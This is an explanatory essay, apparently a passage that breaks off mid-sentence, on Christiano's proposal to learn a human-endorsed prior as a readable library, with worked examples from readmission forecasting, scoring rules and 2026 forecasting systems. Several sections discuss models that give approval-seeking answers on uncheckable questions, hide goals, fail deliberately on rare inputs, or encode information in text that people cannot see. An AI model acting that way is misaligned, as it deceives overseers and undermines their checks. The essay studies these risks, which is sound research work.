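# AI forecasts beyond human reasoning, by amplification or debate over a library no one can read

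## Why forecasts may need more knowledge than a person can read

Some forecasts depend on more evidence than any person could read. Before discharging a patient, for example, a hospital needs to know how likely the patient is to be readmitted within 30 days, and some of the most accurate estimates now come from AI models trained on the records of millions of other patients. In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to use that much evidence without leaving the reasoning to a model that no one can inspect. An AI would write down what it had learned from past data in a library of text, and forecasts would be based on the library, using standards that people endorse. The library would be too large for anyone to read in full, so people would need other AI systems to help them consult it and decide whether to believe it.

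The hospital question shows how much data a forecast can draw on. Readmission forecasts help staff plan discharges and follow-up visits, and forecasts of how long patients will stay help them manage beds. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models for such questions on the records of 118 million patients, which contained 115 billion events such as diagnoses, lab results and medication orders. Given one patient's history, such a model generates possible continuations, event by event. If 12 of 80 simulated futures contain a new admission within 30 days, the forecast is 15%.

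Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, tested a larger successor on 10,000 adult hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had received a higher risk forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new model scored 0.799, its predecessor 0.772, and a conventional model built only for this task 0.719.

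Doctors can also forecast readmissions, though not from 118 million charts. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2023) compared six physicians with an earlier model, trained on 7.25 million clinical notes, on the same 20 discharge summaries. At the same rate of false alarms, the model caught 82% of the readmissions and the median physician caught 50%. Only 11 of the 20 patients were readmitted, so the difference amounts to three or four people and is only suggestive.

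### How to score a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1, and a single outcome can rarely show it to be wrong. If a patient with a 15% forecast comes back, the forecaster may still have had the odds right. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts and a rule for grading them. Meteorologists had argued about such rules for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one now called the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the forecasts p and the outcomes x, with x equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

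Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the patient returns and 0.16 if not. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p, so squaring the error means that forecasters always do best by saying what they believe.

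A real case shows what the score picks up. Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions as well as the LACE index*, asked hospital staff to forecast readmission for 359 patients. The attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge) gave an average of 48.1% to the patients who later came back and 31.1% to the others. Had they said exactly that every time, the squared gaps would have been 0.519² = 0.27 and 0.311² = 0.10. Their forecasts also varied a good deal around those averages, with standard deviations of 28.4 and 25.4 points, and this adds 0.08 and 0.06. The average costs are then about 0.35 for the 75 returning patients they rated and 0.16 for the other 274:

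(75 × 0.35 + 274 × 0.16) / 349 ≈ 0.20

Someone who knew the overall readmission rate, 22%, and forecast it for every patient would have scored better, about 0.17. Yet the attendings ranked patients better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.689. About half of their shortfall on the Brier score came from forecasts that were too high, averaging about 35% when 22% of patients came back. The rest came from forecasts that varied more between patients than the doctors' ability to tell them apart justified. A forecaster can rank patients well and still give the wrong odds, and a hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs the right odds. The 0.799 above measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are right. Waxler and colleagues found that their largest model's probabilities for the number of hospital visits in a year closely matched what happened, and Nagarathnam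 and colleagues call for checks of the newer model's probabilities at individual sites.

### Priors, and the huskies on snow

All these scores come from cases whose outcomes people already know. Planning concerns new questions, which may differ in kind from the past ones. When they do, a good record is not enough. It also matters which of the many patterns in the past data a forecaster applies to the new questions. That depends on the forecaster's prior, which is how plausible the forecaster found each hypothesis before seeing the data.

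Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, illustrates this with dog photographs. Suppose the labelled photos include many huskies, and every one of them happens to stand on snow. In the photos still to be labelled, some huskies stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well:

- a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf;
- if the bottom half of the picture has a lot of white pixels, it is a husky.

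Both rules fit every photo, so the photos give no reason to favour either. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better one of them predicted the data. Here that factor is 1, so the odds stay the same. Someone who began by thinking the wolf-like dog rule a thousand times more plausible than the white pixels rule still thinks so after seeing the photos, and labels the dog on grass correctly.

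A neural network also has something like a prior, but nobody chose it for being sensible. It comes from the network's design and the way it is trained, which make some functions easier to reach than others. Depending on the method, training may end at the function with the smallest weights or the first one the search finds. This has little to do with what dogs are, and "white pixels below" is an easy function to find. A network that learned it would score perfectly on the snow photos and fail on the grass photos.

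Barnes would fix this by searching for written instructions that fit the labelled photos and that people also find believable. People then apply the instructions to the new photos, and a model learns to imitate their answers. The goal, in Barnes's words, is "how a human would answer if they'd looked at all the data". Barnes admits that this is an absurd amount of trouble for dogs, because anyone can buy a guide to dog breeds. The method would be worth the trouble where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from examples.

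Medical forecasting shows what may be a sign of this problem. Jiang and colleagues tested their readmission model on randomly drawn notes from the same period as its training notes, then on notes from a later period. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80. Some of that drop may come from snow-like shortcuts and some from real changes in patients and treatment, but the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. A human prior isn't always better, either. A rule that seems odd to every doctor may be true, so strong evidence should be able to overturn first impressions, but this isn't a reason to drop the prior altogether.

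### Information that no one can check

Readmission forecasts are easy to check, because after 30 days everyone can see what happened. Many questions that matter more never resolve so clearly, and Christiano worries mainly about those. He calls information accessible if people can check it themselves or if a model trained on checkable questions would supply it anyway, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, a model might predict Alice's next words, which are accessible, using a detailed internal representation of her thoughts, but the thoughts themselves would still be inaccessible. Hidden damage inside a machine may also be inaccessible, even though people can check whether the machine breaks tomorrow. Long-range forecasts are harder to classify, because a model that does well a day ahead might also do well a year ahead, but Christiano did not know whether to count on it.

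Suppose developers want to know what Alice is thinking, and they reward a model for answers that are consistent and sound plausible. Two strategies would earn the full reward. The model could honestly put its internal representation of Alice into words, or it could predict which answer the trainer will like best and give that one. Both strategies produce true answers where the trainer can check them and convincing answers where the trainer can't. As in the husky example, where a classifier could rely on either the dog or the snow, the training data fit both strategies, so the network's built-in biases determine which one it learns.

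Christiano argues that those leanings may well favour answers that win approval. A model needs extra machinery to put hidden knowledge into words, but a good predictor can predict a trainer's reaction like any other observable event. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition of his ideas written for an alignment training programme, also says the problem arises because developers can reward only what they can observe. On questions they cannot check, they may end up rewarding only plausibility.

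Christiano saw two dangers in this, which led him to treat the network's prior as a safety problem. The first is that an AI pursuing an easily measured goal can use everything it has learned, while people who ask which plan would leave them in a good position get only what sounds good. He compared this to a company that makes every decision by experiments on things it can easily measure, and so loses its customers' goodwill and lets its code deteriorate. The second is that training might produce a network that pursues some goal of its own and predicts well only because good predictions serve that goal for now. Once nobody could check the predictions, it might stop making good ones. Christiano thought both dangers were serious obstacles in theory but was unsure how much they would matter in practice. A better prior may not remove the second danger, since a network trained to imitate human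 forecasts could hide a goal just as well. Any cure for hidden goals might also make the special prior unnecessary.

The worry has persisted as models have improved. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that getting answers people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals they intended. Christiano, who had helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings, spoke at the same event. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published that month, summarises his view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

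### The library, amplification and debate

Christiano's 2020 proposal is to learn the prior directly, as text that people can read instead of as weights in a network. This text, the library, contains the background claims, models and estimates that a forecast takes as given. In the simplest version, it is a few pages that a person reads before forecasting. For an epidemic, they might include a method for extrapolating a trend in cases and an estimate that each infected person infects between two and three others. An AI searches for the text that best combines plausibility with success on past questions. A few pages can't hold everything that can be learned from 118 million patient records, so the ambitious version is a library of books, perhaps trillions of words long. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering every question after a few hours with Wikipedia, then training a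 model to imitate the answers. The model would beat any unaided person, but its answers would still come from human ways of weighing evidence.

Amplification is one way to use a library that nobody can read. A person with a hard question splits it into parts and gives them to AI assistants, which may split them again, until each part is small enough to answer from a short passage. The person then combines the answers. If the question is about a patient about to go home, one assistant might look up heart failure in the library, and another might look up the patient's new drug.

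In debate, two AIs argue for different forecasts, assuming everything in the library is true. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the passages each AI quotes in support and picks a winner. The hope is that if one AI argues for a bad forecast, the other can find a passage that shows what is wrong with it.

### Three meanings of "beyond human level"

People use the phrase for at least three different achievements.

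*Better than one unaided person* means beating someone who makes the forecast alone, with ordinary knowledge and limited time. The readmission model beat the median of six physicians in a very small test.

An AI forecasts *better than the best human teams* if it beats people with strong forecasting records who pool their judgement and have time to research. Beating a busy doctor who is discharging a patient gives no evidence that it meets this standard.

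Forecasts drawn from a library are *as good as a model trained directly on the data* if they match those of an ordinary network that learned from the same past cases, with no library and no regard for what people find believable. In the hospital example, they would have to match both the model's 0.799 and its Brier score on the same patients.

Which of these standards is hardest to beat can depend on how many similar past cases there are. Where there are millions, as in hospitals, a directly trained model sets a very high standard, and a method could beat every doctor and still fall short of it. For a rare kind of political crisis, a directly trained model may have almost nothing to learn from, and a good human team may be harder to beat.

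Christiano wanted the library's forecasts to be at least as accurate as those of a network trained directly on the data when new questions were of the same kind as the past ones, and to generalise as people would on reflection when they were of a different kind. If the inspectable method forecasts worse than direct training, hospitals, companies and governments have a standing reason to use direct training instead. A library of a few readable pages would not meet that standard, and might not even match a person who had spent years practising on the past questions. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes an interview in which Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, said that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, only what looked like the right direction.

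## Fitting a library to past questions and using it on new ones

Christiano built his procedure up from a case that needs no AI. If there are only a few dozen past questions and a few dozen new ones, a planner can hire someone to study the past questions and forecast the new ones. If there are too many new questions for one person, the planner can pay people to forecast a random sample and train a model to predict what they would say about the rest. Neither arrangement works when there are millions of past questions, because nobody can study them all. The library, at first only a few pages long, is meant to solve this problem.

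With a library, the procedure has four steps:

1. People read candidate libraries and judge how plausible each one is, before anyone checks it against the past questions.
2. People forecast some past questions, taking a candidate library as given. Developers train a reader model, f, to predict these forecasts.
3. A search program keeps rewriting the library to find the text that best combines plausibility with accurate forecasts of the past questions.
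4. People use the winning library to forecast a random sample of the new questions, and developers train a model to imitate them on the rest.

### The score

The search in step 3 tries to find the library Z with the highest score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

The sum runs over the past questions, where x is the question, y is what happened, and f(y | x, Z) is the reader model's prediction of the probability that a person who believed the library Z would have given to y. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 if that predicted probability is 100%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 3.0 if it is 5%. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the score applies Bayes' rule to whole libraries.

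People supply both the prior and the forecasts that f learns to predict. Only the outcomes come from the past questions. The reader model is used to save labour, because a search that tries 1,000 libraries on ten questions needs 10,000 forecasts, and a realistic search would need far more than anyone could pay for.

One reader of the proposal asked what would stop f from learning facts about the past questions by itself, making the library unnecessary. Christiano replied that learning them would not help f in training, because developers train it only to predict what a person would say after reading the library. A fact about the data can raise the score only if it is in the library, where people can see it. This holds only if the people in step 2 don't already know how the past questions turned out. If they remember that a bill passed, they will give it a high probability whatever the library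 contains, and f will learn to do the same.

### Ten bills and two rules

Suppose the past questions ask whether ten bills passed in some legislature. The majority party's bills all passed and the others all failed. By coincidence, every bill that passed has a title beginning with a letter from A to M, and every bill that failed has a title beginning with a letter from N to Z. Two short libraries fit these facts:

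- Library A: the majority party's bills pass and the others fail. This rule is right 80% of the time.
- Library B: bills with titles from A to M pass and the others fail. This rule is right 95% of the time.

People find the party rule fairly plausible and give Library A a prior of 1/100. They give Library B 1/100,000. Someone who believes Library A gives 80% to what happened on each of the ten bills, and someone who believes Library B gives 95%. The scores are:

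A: ln(1/100) + 10 × ln(0.80) = −4.61 − 2.23 ≈ −6.8

B: ln(1/100,000) + 10 × ln(0.95) = −11.51 − 0.51 ≈ −12.0

Library A scores 5.2 higher, which makes it about 180 times as probable as Library B. The choice between them affects forecasts when their rules disagree. If the majority party introduces a Water Safety Bill next session, a person using Library A gives it an 80% chance of passing, compared with 5% for a person using Library B.

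Without the prior, the search would have no protection against rules that fit the past outcomes by luck. A rule unrelated to the bills has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten yes-or-no outcomes, so a search through 100,000 such rules would find about 98 that match all ten.

More evidence can outweigh the prior, as it should, but it can also do so for a bad reason. On every bill that both rules get right, Library B gains 0.17, because ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17. Library A starts 6.91 ahead, so Library B overtakes it at the 41st bill:

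| Bills, all predicted correctly | A: party, 80% | B: first letter, 95% | Party, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.84 | −12.03 | −5.12 |
| 40 | −13.53 | −13.56 | −6.66 |
| 41 | −13.75 | −13.62 | −6.71 |
| 100 | −26.92 | −16.64 | −9.73 |

Library B wins because Library A's 80% confidence is too low after 41 correct predictions in a row, not because of the alphabet. The last column gives the scores of a library that uses the party rule at 95% confidence, assuming people find it as plausible as Library A. It fits the bills exactly as well as Library B and stays 6.91 ahead for any number of bills. So even when people's priors are sensible, an absurd library can win because the search didn't include the right sensible one.

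Bills on which the rules disagree are much more informative. If the Water Safety Bill fails, the first-letter rule gains 2.94 on the 95% party rule. Three such bills would overcome prior odds of a thousand to one against the first-letter rule. Overconfidence also lowers a library's score. If a rule is right on eight of ten bills, a library that gives its accuracy as 80% loses 5.0 on them, and one that gives it as 95% loses 6.4.

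Christiano intended the library to be able to give ranges as well as definite claims, like the two to three new infections per case in his epidemic example. The prior term then becomes a penalty for how far the library narrows down what people believed beforehand, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If people began by thinking any number from 0 to 10 equally likely, the penalty for narrowing it to between 2 and 3 is ln(10) = 2.3, and the penalty for narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.5 is ln(100) = 4.6. The more precise library has to make up the extra 2.3 by forecasting the past better. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, a search that finds the best library under a penalty of this kind ends with what an ideal Bayesian would believe after seeing all the past questions.

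### Searching through text

Barnes calls the procedure imitative generalisation because the models only imitate people, and people decide how to generalise from past questions to new ones. Barnes's version trains three models, which could share most of their weights. One predicts how plausible people would find a library, another predicts their forecasts on past questions, and the third predicts their forecasts on new ones. Since few people could say whether a library deserves a probability of 1/100 or 1/100,000, Barnes would show them two libraries, or two answers to a question, and ask which is more plausible. These comparisons are enough for a search, which depends only on how much better one library is than another.

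The models also have to stay accurate as the search changes the drafts. If developers train them on people's reactions to early drafts and the search then moves on to very different ones, their predictions could be badly wrong, and the search would favour drafts that the models overrate. Barnes therefore has people keep judging the current drafts while the developers retrain the models. Christiano pointed out that this makes f easier to get right in one way, since it needs to be accurate only for libraries close to the current one.

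Finding good text may be the hardest part. When developers train a network, they can calculate how a tiny change to each weight would affect the score, then adjust the weights to improve it. This doesn't work for text, because there is nothing halfway between "party" and "first letter". Christiano suggested having people propose libraries, or changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate their proposals. The search would then cover only texts that the model can produce. He thought it plausible that this would be easier than searching over networks, but he also listed the difficulty of the search as one of the two main problems with the approach.

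Barnes adds two limits that apply even to short libraries. Some knowledge is hard to put into words. For instance, explaining how to recognise a dog breed is probably harder than showing someone examples. The argument also assumes that the models can imitate people well. If they can't, the forecasts on new questions will reflect a mixture of what people would conclude and what the models can learn. Barnes calls the result more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

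### What a random sample of new questions buys

Once the search has chosen a library, people use it to forecast the new questions. If there are 100,000 of these, people might forecast 5,000 drawn at random, and developers might train a model on 4,000 of those forecasts and keep 1,000 back to test it. The 4,000 are drawn from the same distribution as the questions the model will go on to answer. This is why step 4 asks people for new forecasts even though the developers already have a model that predicts what people say about past questions. Unlike the husky classifier, the new model never has to generalize from an old kind of question to a new one, because a person with the library does that.

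Random sampling also lets developers measure how well the model imitates people's forecasts. If none of its forecasts on the 1,000 questions kept back differs badly from people's, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its forecasts on the other questions do. But this check only measures agreement with people who took the library as true, so if the search had selected the first-letter rule, the model would reproduce the rule's mistakes and still pass.

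The guarantee also depends on drawing a random sample of the new questions, which nobody can do today for questions that planners will ask next year. Christiano accepted that in practice the questions would drift between training and use. He regarded this as the robustness problem that every trained model has, and said the aim was to leave it as the only difficulty.

People also don't fully determine how the model behaves. One commenter observed that two networks of different designs trained on the same sample will still disagree on some questions, and the people's forecasts can't explain that difference. Christiano claimed only that the network's built-in tendencies no longer determine how lessons carry over from one kind of question to another. When someone asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still misclassify adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly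 to fool it, he answered that it would, for the same reason existing classifiers do.

### Failures too rare to show up

A random sample reveals common failures and can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a model trains on N questions and then answers 10N more from the same pool. It can't tell which questions are for training, but on any question it gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N). The chance of at least one disastrous answer is:

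during training: 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

in later use: 1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

The model has about a 57% chance of getting through training without a failure and then failing in use. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure in advance, developers would have to check about 30N questions, three times as many as the model will answer in use.

For most forecasting this hardly matters, because one absurd forecast about a bill in every 100,000 barely changes the average score. It matters if a single answer can do lasting harm, and above all if the failure is deliberate. The commenter who raised this example was worried about a model with its own aims, which might behave well almost all the time and cause a catastrophe once. Another commenter agreed that random sampling helps a great deal but said that training on finite data could still produce such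 a deceptive model.

Christiano conceded that random sampling limits only the average error, and that developers need some other method for failures so rare that they never appear in training. He had in mind something like adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. But he considered rare failures a separate problem from the one his proposal addresses. Adversarial training needs a way to recognise bad behaviour, which developers lack on questions that nobody can check. The library is supposed to provide one by giving people a basis for deciding what a good answer would be.

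This division of the problem seems fair, but it assumes that the library is sound. Another commenter asked how developers could get a trustworthy prior out of a network that might already have harmful aims, since such a network could write slanted text that looks safe. If the library is only a few pages long, people can at least read all of it before they use it.

### When the readers need AI help

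A larger library removes that safeguard and raises another objection. The people in step 4 now need AI assistants to find and interpret the relevant passages, and these assistants are networks too. If developers train them on past questions and then use them on new ones, the forecasts again depend on how a network generalizes, and the library was meant to avoid that dependence.

Christiano answered that developers should never train an assistant only on past questions and then run it on new ones. They could train a separate assistant for each set, or one assistant on both. For the new questions, the process would start again with unaided people and build up from there, so the assistants' training would always include questions like the ones they face.

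His critic then asked why the library was still needed, since people with assistants who can consult an enormous library could consult the past questions instead. Christiano replied that the forecasts must be as good as those of an ordinary network, which learns from the past questions. The assisted people would therefore have to learn at least as much from the data as the network does, and somebody would still have to work out how. The critic found this compelling but not decisive, and suggested that the library is clearly better if it is much smaller than the data. A hospital could then condense 118 million patient records once and use the result for every patient, instead of having the assistants go through the records again for each forecast. Christiano thought such condensing was possible in principle, because a trained network's weights are already a condensed version of its data, and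 the library only has to match them.

### Systems that write their own forecasting notes

Several systems published in 2026 do something close to step 3. They give a language model questions whose outcomes are now known, have it write notes about what it should have done, and use the notes on later questions. The notes are usually short enough to read, so they resemble Christiano's library of a few pages.

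*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts its notes by type of question, such as who will win a team sports match or whether a commodity will reach a certain price by a certain date. For each type, one set of notes lists the factors worth checking, how each usually affects the forecast, and common mistakes in using it. Another set gives advice on turning evidence into probabilities. When a new question arrives, the system finds the notes for its type, and a model reads them, searches the web and makes a forecast. After the outcome is known, the model analyses the question again with the later evidence and compares the result with its original reasoning. It then looks for lessons that recur across several questions and revises the notes. It is instructed to leave out names, dates and results, so that the notes don't become a list of answers.

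The tests used questions about real events from Prophet Arena, which draws them from prediction markets, and FutureX, which adds new ones every week. The table gives average Brier scores over four weeks. Each score is the sum of the squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so these scores aren't comparable with the hospital scores. The middle column shows the best of four general-purpose memory systems that Chang and colleagues adapted to forecasting.

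| Model and test | No notes | Best rival | ForecastCompass notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.216 |

The averages slightly overstate the benefit of the notes, because the researchers used the first of the four weeks to choose how many times to revise them. Leaving that week out barely changes GPT-5-mini's result on Prophet Arena, where the notes still halve the score, from 0.157 to 0.078. On FutureX, the score is still better with the notes (0.175) than without them (0.218), but the best rival is now almost as good (0.179). Over six further weeks of FutureX, the average was 0.196 with the notes and 0.227 without them. The notes therefore seem to help, though on FutureX the benefit is modest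 and may not depend much on this particular design.

Some of the notes' content is also less impressive than the scores. The first factor in the notes on sports matches is the betting market's expectation, and the advice is to start from the market's odds. This is good advice, but a forecaster who follows it is partly copying other people's forecasts. The advice in the notes on commodity prices is to rely heavily on official prices published the same day. People could probably have come up with either piece of advice without studying thousands of cases.

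A small experiment by Chang and colleagues bears on the case for a prior. They considered accepting a revision only if it improved forecasts on resolved questions held back from the same week. On those questions, notes revised once scored 0.142 and notes revised twice scored 0.168. The following week, when the topics had changed, the order reversed, with scores of 0.240 and 0.209. The notes that better fitted the first week's questions did worse on the new ones. This is a single comparison on few questions, but it matches the failure that Christiano expected from choosing by fit alone.

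*ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system that does choose this way. One model searches and forecasts using a bank of written advice. Another model condenses the search results for it, using written procedures and small programs. The system keeps a change to the advice only if it improves the score on a validation set. New procedures and programs must run successfully on the same set, and the system uses their scores to choose which ones to build on. The validation set has only five questions for each of eight categories in Prophet Arena, and 20 of the 208 questions in FutureX.

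With Qwen3.5-Flash, the Brier score on Prophet Arena fell from 0.206, when the model only read its search results, to 0.147. The best rival memory system scored 0.176. On FutureX, the share of correct answers rose from 33.0% to 41.1%, compared with 35.0% for the best rival. With GPT-5.4-Nano, the Brier score fell from 0.208 to 0.184 and the share of correct answers rose from 27.7% to 38.8%.

The written advice, the part most like a library, helped one model but not the other. When only the advice could change, Qwen3.5-Flash rose to 38.9% on FutureX, which was most of the gain it made with the full method. GPT-5.4-Nano stayed at 27.7% and did slightly worse on Prophet Arena.

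There are also reasons to discount the headline figures. After each run, the researchers took the five versions with the best validation scores, tried them all on the test questions and reported the best result. With 188 test questions, chance moves a score near 40% by about 3.6 percentage points either way. The best of five equally good versions could therefore look up to about four points better than it is, though probably less, since all five answered the same questions. The gain on FutureX also depended on how the model searched. In eight other search settings, the gain ranged from 0.6 to 7.9 points, and with a different search provider the model scored 43.9% without the system's help. The gains on Prophet Arena were steadier. Finally, the researchers divided the questions at random, so the test questions were of the same kind as the ones the system learned from. The experiment therefore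 doesn't show whether the advice would help with a different kind of question, which is what the library is for.

Learning from a handful of outcomes is risky because an outcome is a noisy guide to what the forecast should have been. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated this problem using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage chance. The model had to give the right number, but it was scored only against a random draw, which came out as 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. In one run, the model learned nearly as well as one rewarded for the correct answer. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model given no information about the answers.

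*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the noise differently. It has a model forecast each question twice, once with advice compiled from past cases and once without. The system then gives more weight to the cases behind advice that helped, so that it uses them more often, and less weight to those behind advice that hurt. Over ten weeks and 500 Prophet Arena questions, this improved the Brier score by 20.8%. Comparing the two forecasts directly measures what a note adds, which is close to what the second term of Christiano's score measures. The test for admitting a new note is weaker, because the system tries the note on the same question that prompted it, where hindsight makes success easy.

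*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) hides the outcomes from the AI judge that assesses how well the forecaster researched and reasoned, so that good reasoning isn't marked down because the forecast turned out wrong. Notes from 88 past forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.135 to 0.128, and notes from 262 lowered it to 0.122, with no change to the model's weights. The full system, which also includes further training of the model, ranked first on FutureX for three consecutive weeks. But the system wrote more than 1,300 notes from the 262 forecasts, about five for each, so the notes are closer to a set of annotations than to a condensed account of what the forecasts had in common.

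### No one judges the notes

None of these four systems has the first term of Christiano's score. Chang and colleagues had the notes graded for accuracy and generality, but the grader was another model, GPT-5.2, and the grades did not affect which notes the system kept. They acknowledge that stored notes remain hard to interpret and verify. *ForeDreamer* keeps a piece of advice if it raises the validation score, whatever a person would think of it. A rule with no connection to the questions has a 1 in 32 chance of matching five yes-or-no outcomes, so a validation set of five offers little protection against such rules. Language models seldom propose anything as silly as the first-letter rule, because they have learned from human writing what sounds reasonable. That gives these systems an informal prior, but it comes from the network and people have not endorsed it.

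They also lack a reader who takes the notes as given. ForecastCompass instructs the model to treat the factors in its notes as weak suggestions and to discard any that don't fit. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it lets the model draw on anything else it knows, so a good score doesn't show that the knowledge behind it is in the notes. People also don't forecast a random sample of the new questions, so there are no human forecasts to compare with the model's.

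Research outside forecasting suggests how a system might learn a human prior without asking anyone for a number like 1/100,000. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) presents a model that learns concepts by proposing a limited number of descriptions in ordinary English and weighing each by its prior and its fit to the examples. People see a few examples of a concept and judge whether a new item belongs, and training adjusts the prior until the model's probabilities match the share who said yes. For the ten bills, this would mean asking people whether the Water Safety Bill will pass and inferring from their answers how plausible they find the first-letter rule. However, the descriptions in that work are short, and even a few pages of a library would contain many claims.

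## Ways to represent a library too large to write out

A library trillions of words long is too large to write out, so the proposal needs another way to represent it. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano considered long text, a model that produces the text on request, a tree of summaries, and a compact code from which a model generates the rest. Barnes added a neural network with written notes on its parts. A good design would be able to represent anything a network could learn, be improvable by search, and still be understandable to people. No design clearly meets all three requirements.

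### Plain text

If the library is written as text, people can read any passage of it without special tools. Christiano argued that if amplification or debate works at all, text is in some sense universal, so requiring it rules out little. But he thought complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than the model that reads it. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would take about 7,600 years to read a trillion words.

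AI assistants could find the relevant passages, but some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gives the example of a blind person labelling dog photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to work through each picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Diagrams would help sighted people label dogs, but it is much less clear what would help anyone follow instructions about protein folding.

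One commenter pointed out that a long text can also contain patterns that are useful to a machine but meaningless to people. Suppose the library always uses "big" in a sentence about a bill that passed and "large" in a sentence about one that failed. Ten such choices would record the outcomes of all ten bills from the earlier example. A machine that knew this rule would predict every outcome, but a person reading the same page would learn nothing. The commenter suggested training a model to detect text that doesn't look human, but expected some incomprehensible content to get through. A detector strict enough to stop all of it would also stop the library from going beyond human knowledge.

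Christiano replied that the library's only use is to inform a person's forecast. A person makes the same forecast whether they read "big" or "large", so a reader model that used the trick would predict the person wrongly, and training would correct it.

This answers the objection as long as the reader model predicts people accurately. But Christiano also accepted that such models would have adversarial examples, and a search through millions of texts may well find them. A meaningless string that made the reader model overconfident would raise a library's score until someone showed that draft to people. The reply is also weaker when the reader is a person with AI assistants, because a pattern might sway an assistant without the person seeing it. The assistants' training would have to prevent this too.

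### A model that returns any word on request

A model that produces words when needed could represent a trillion-word library without anyone having to store the text. Given the number i, the model would return the i-th word, so a person could read the first page by asking for words 1 to 300. The model could be far smaller than the text.

Christiano thought this was unlikely to work for flat text, meaning one long sequence of words, because the wrong format would make the model's job too hard. To return word 700,000,000,000, the model has to work out which book and sentence that number falls in, and its answer has to fit the words it would give for the neighbouring numbers. If the search improves the library by adding one word to the first page, every later word moves along by one, and the right answer to almost every request changes. A person who wants to know about heart failure also wouldn't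 know which word numbers to request.

Another worry is that some chapters might matter only for new questions, so nobody would open them during training. Christiano answered that a chapter unnecessary for every past question makes the library more complex without improving its fit. The model that judges the library's plausibility would therefore be rewarded for finding the chapter and counting it against the library. If this model is good at finding such chapters, training should reach every part of the text, at least indirectly.

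### A tree that unpacks into readable pieces

Christiano preferred a tree, in which each complex item unpacks into slightly simpler ones until a person can read them. The model only has to unpack one level at a time. A hospital's tree might start with an item about which patients return after heart failure. That item could unpack into items about drugs, age and care at home, and the drugs item into one for each drug. Rewriting a sentence about one drug would not change the other branches.

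The design comes from Christiano's earlier idea of approval-maximizing representations, which are formats that a machine can use efficiently and that people can check by translating them back. In the simplest case, a model compresses an image into a code. The overseer can't read the code, but can compare the original image with the one the model reconstructs from the code. If the model also learns to edit codes, for instance to turn a winter scene into a summer one, the overseer can decode the result and judge the picture.

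For knowledge, the smallest pieces are snippets of about 20 English words, which a person can read in five seconds. A message combines up to 1,000 snippets. A model learns to compress each message into a single symbol, up to 1,000 of these symbols form a message at the next level, and so on. Two levels can hold a million snippets. Four levels can hold a trillion, or about 20 trillion words, yet a person could reach any snippet in four steps. People can't read the symbols at the higher levels, so they check each new level with the help of AI assistants that have already learned to work with the level below.

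Each level of compression loses some detail, and if each keeps 95% of what matters, four levels keep about 81%. The overseer decides what counts as a good reconstruction, so the model may learn to drop details that people don't expect to matter. That is a problem because the library is supposed to contain things people hadn't noticed. Branches can also contradict each other. One branch might contain a recommendation for a drug and another a warning that it is dangerous for the same patients, and a person who opened only one would not know about the conflict. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the idea was realistic, though he saw no obstacle in principle.

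### A compact code for the whole library

None of these formats makes a huge library easy to search for. To compare two candidate libraries, the reader model must receive each one as input in some form, and it can't take in a trillion words. Even the network that generates those words would take too much compute to use as an input. Christiano's solution gives each candidate library a compact code, z, a fairly short list of numbers. A generator takes the code and a request and returns the requested part of the library, so a different code produces a different library.

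The library and the reader model are then optimised together, through the code:

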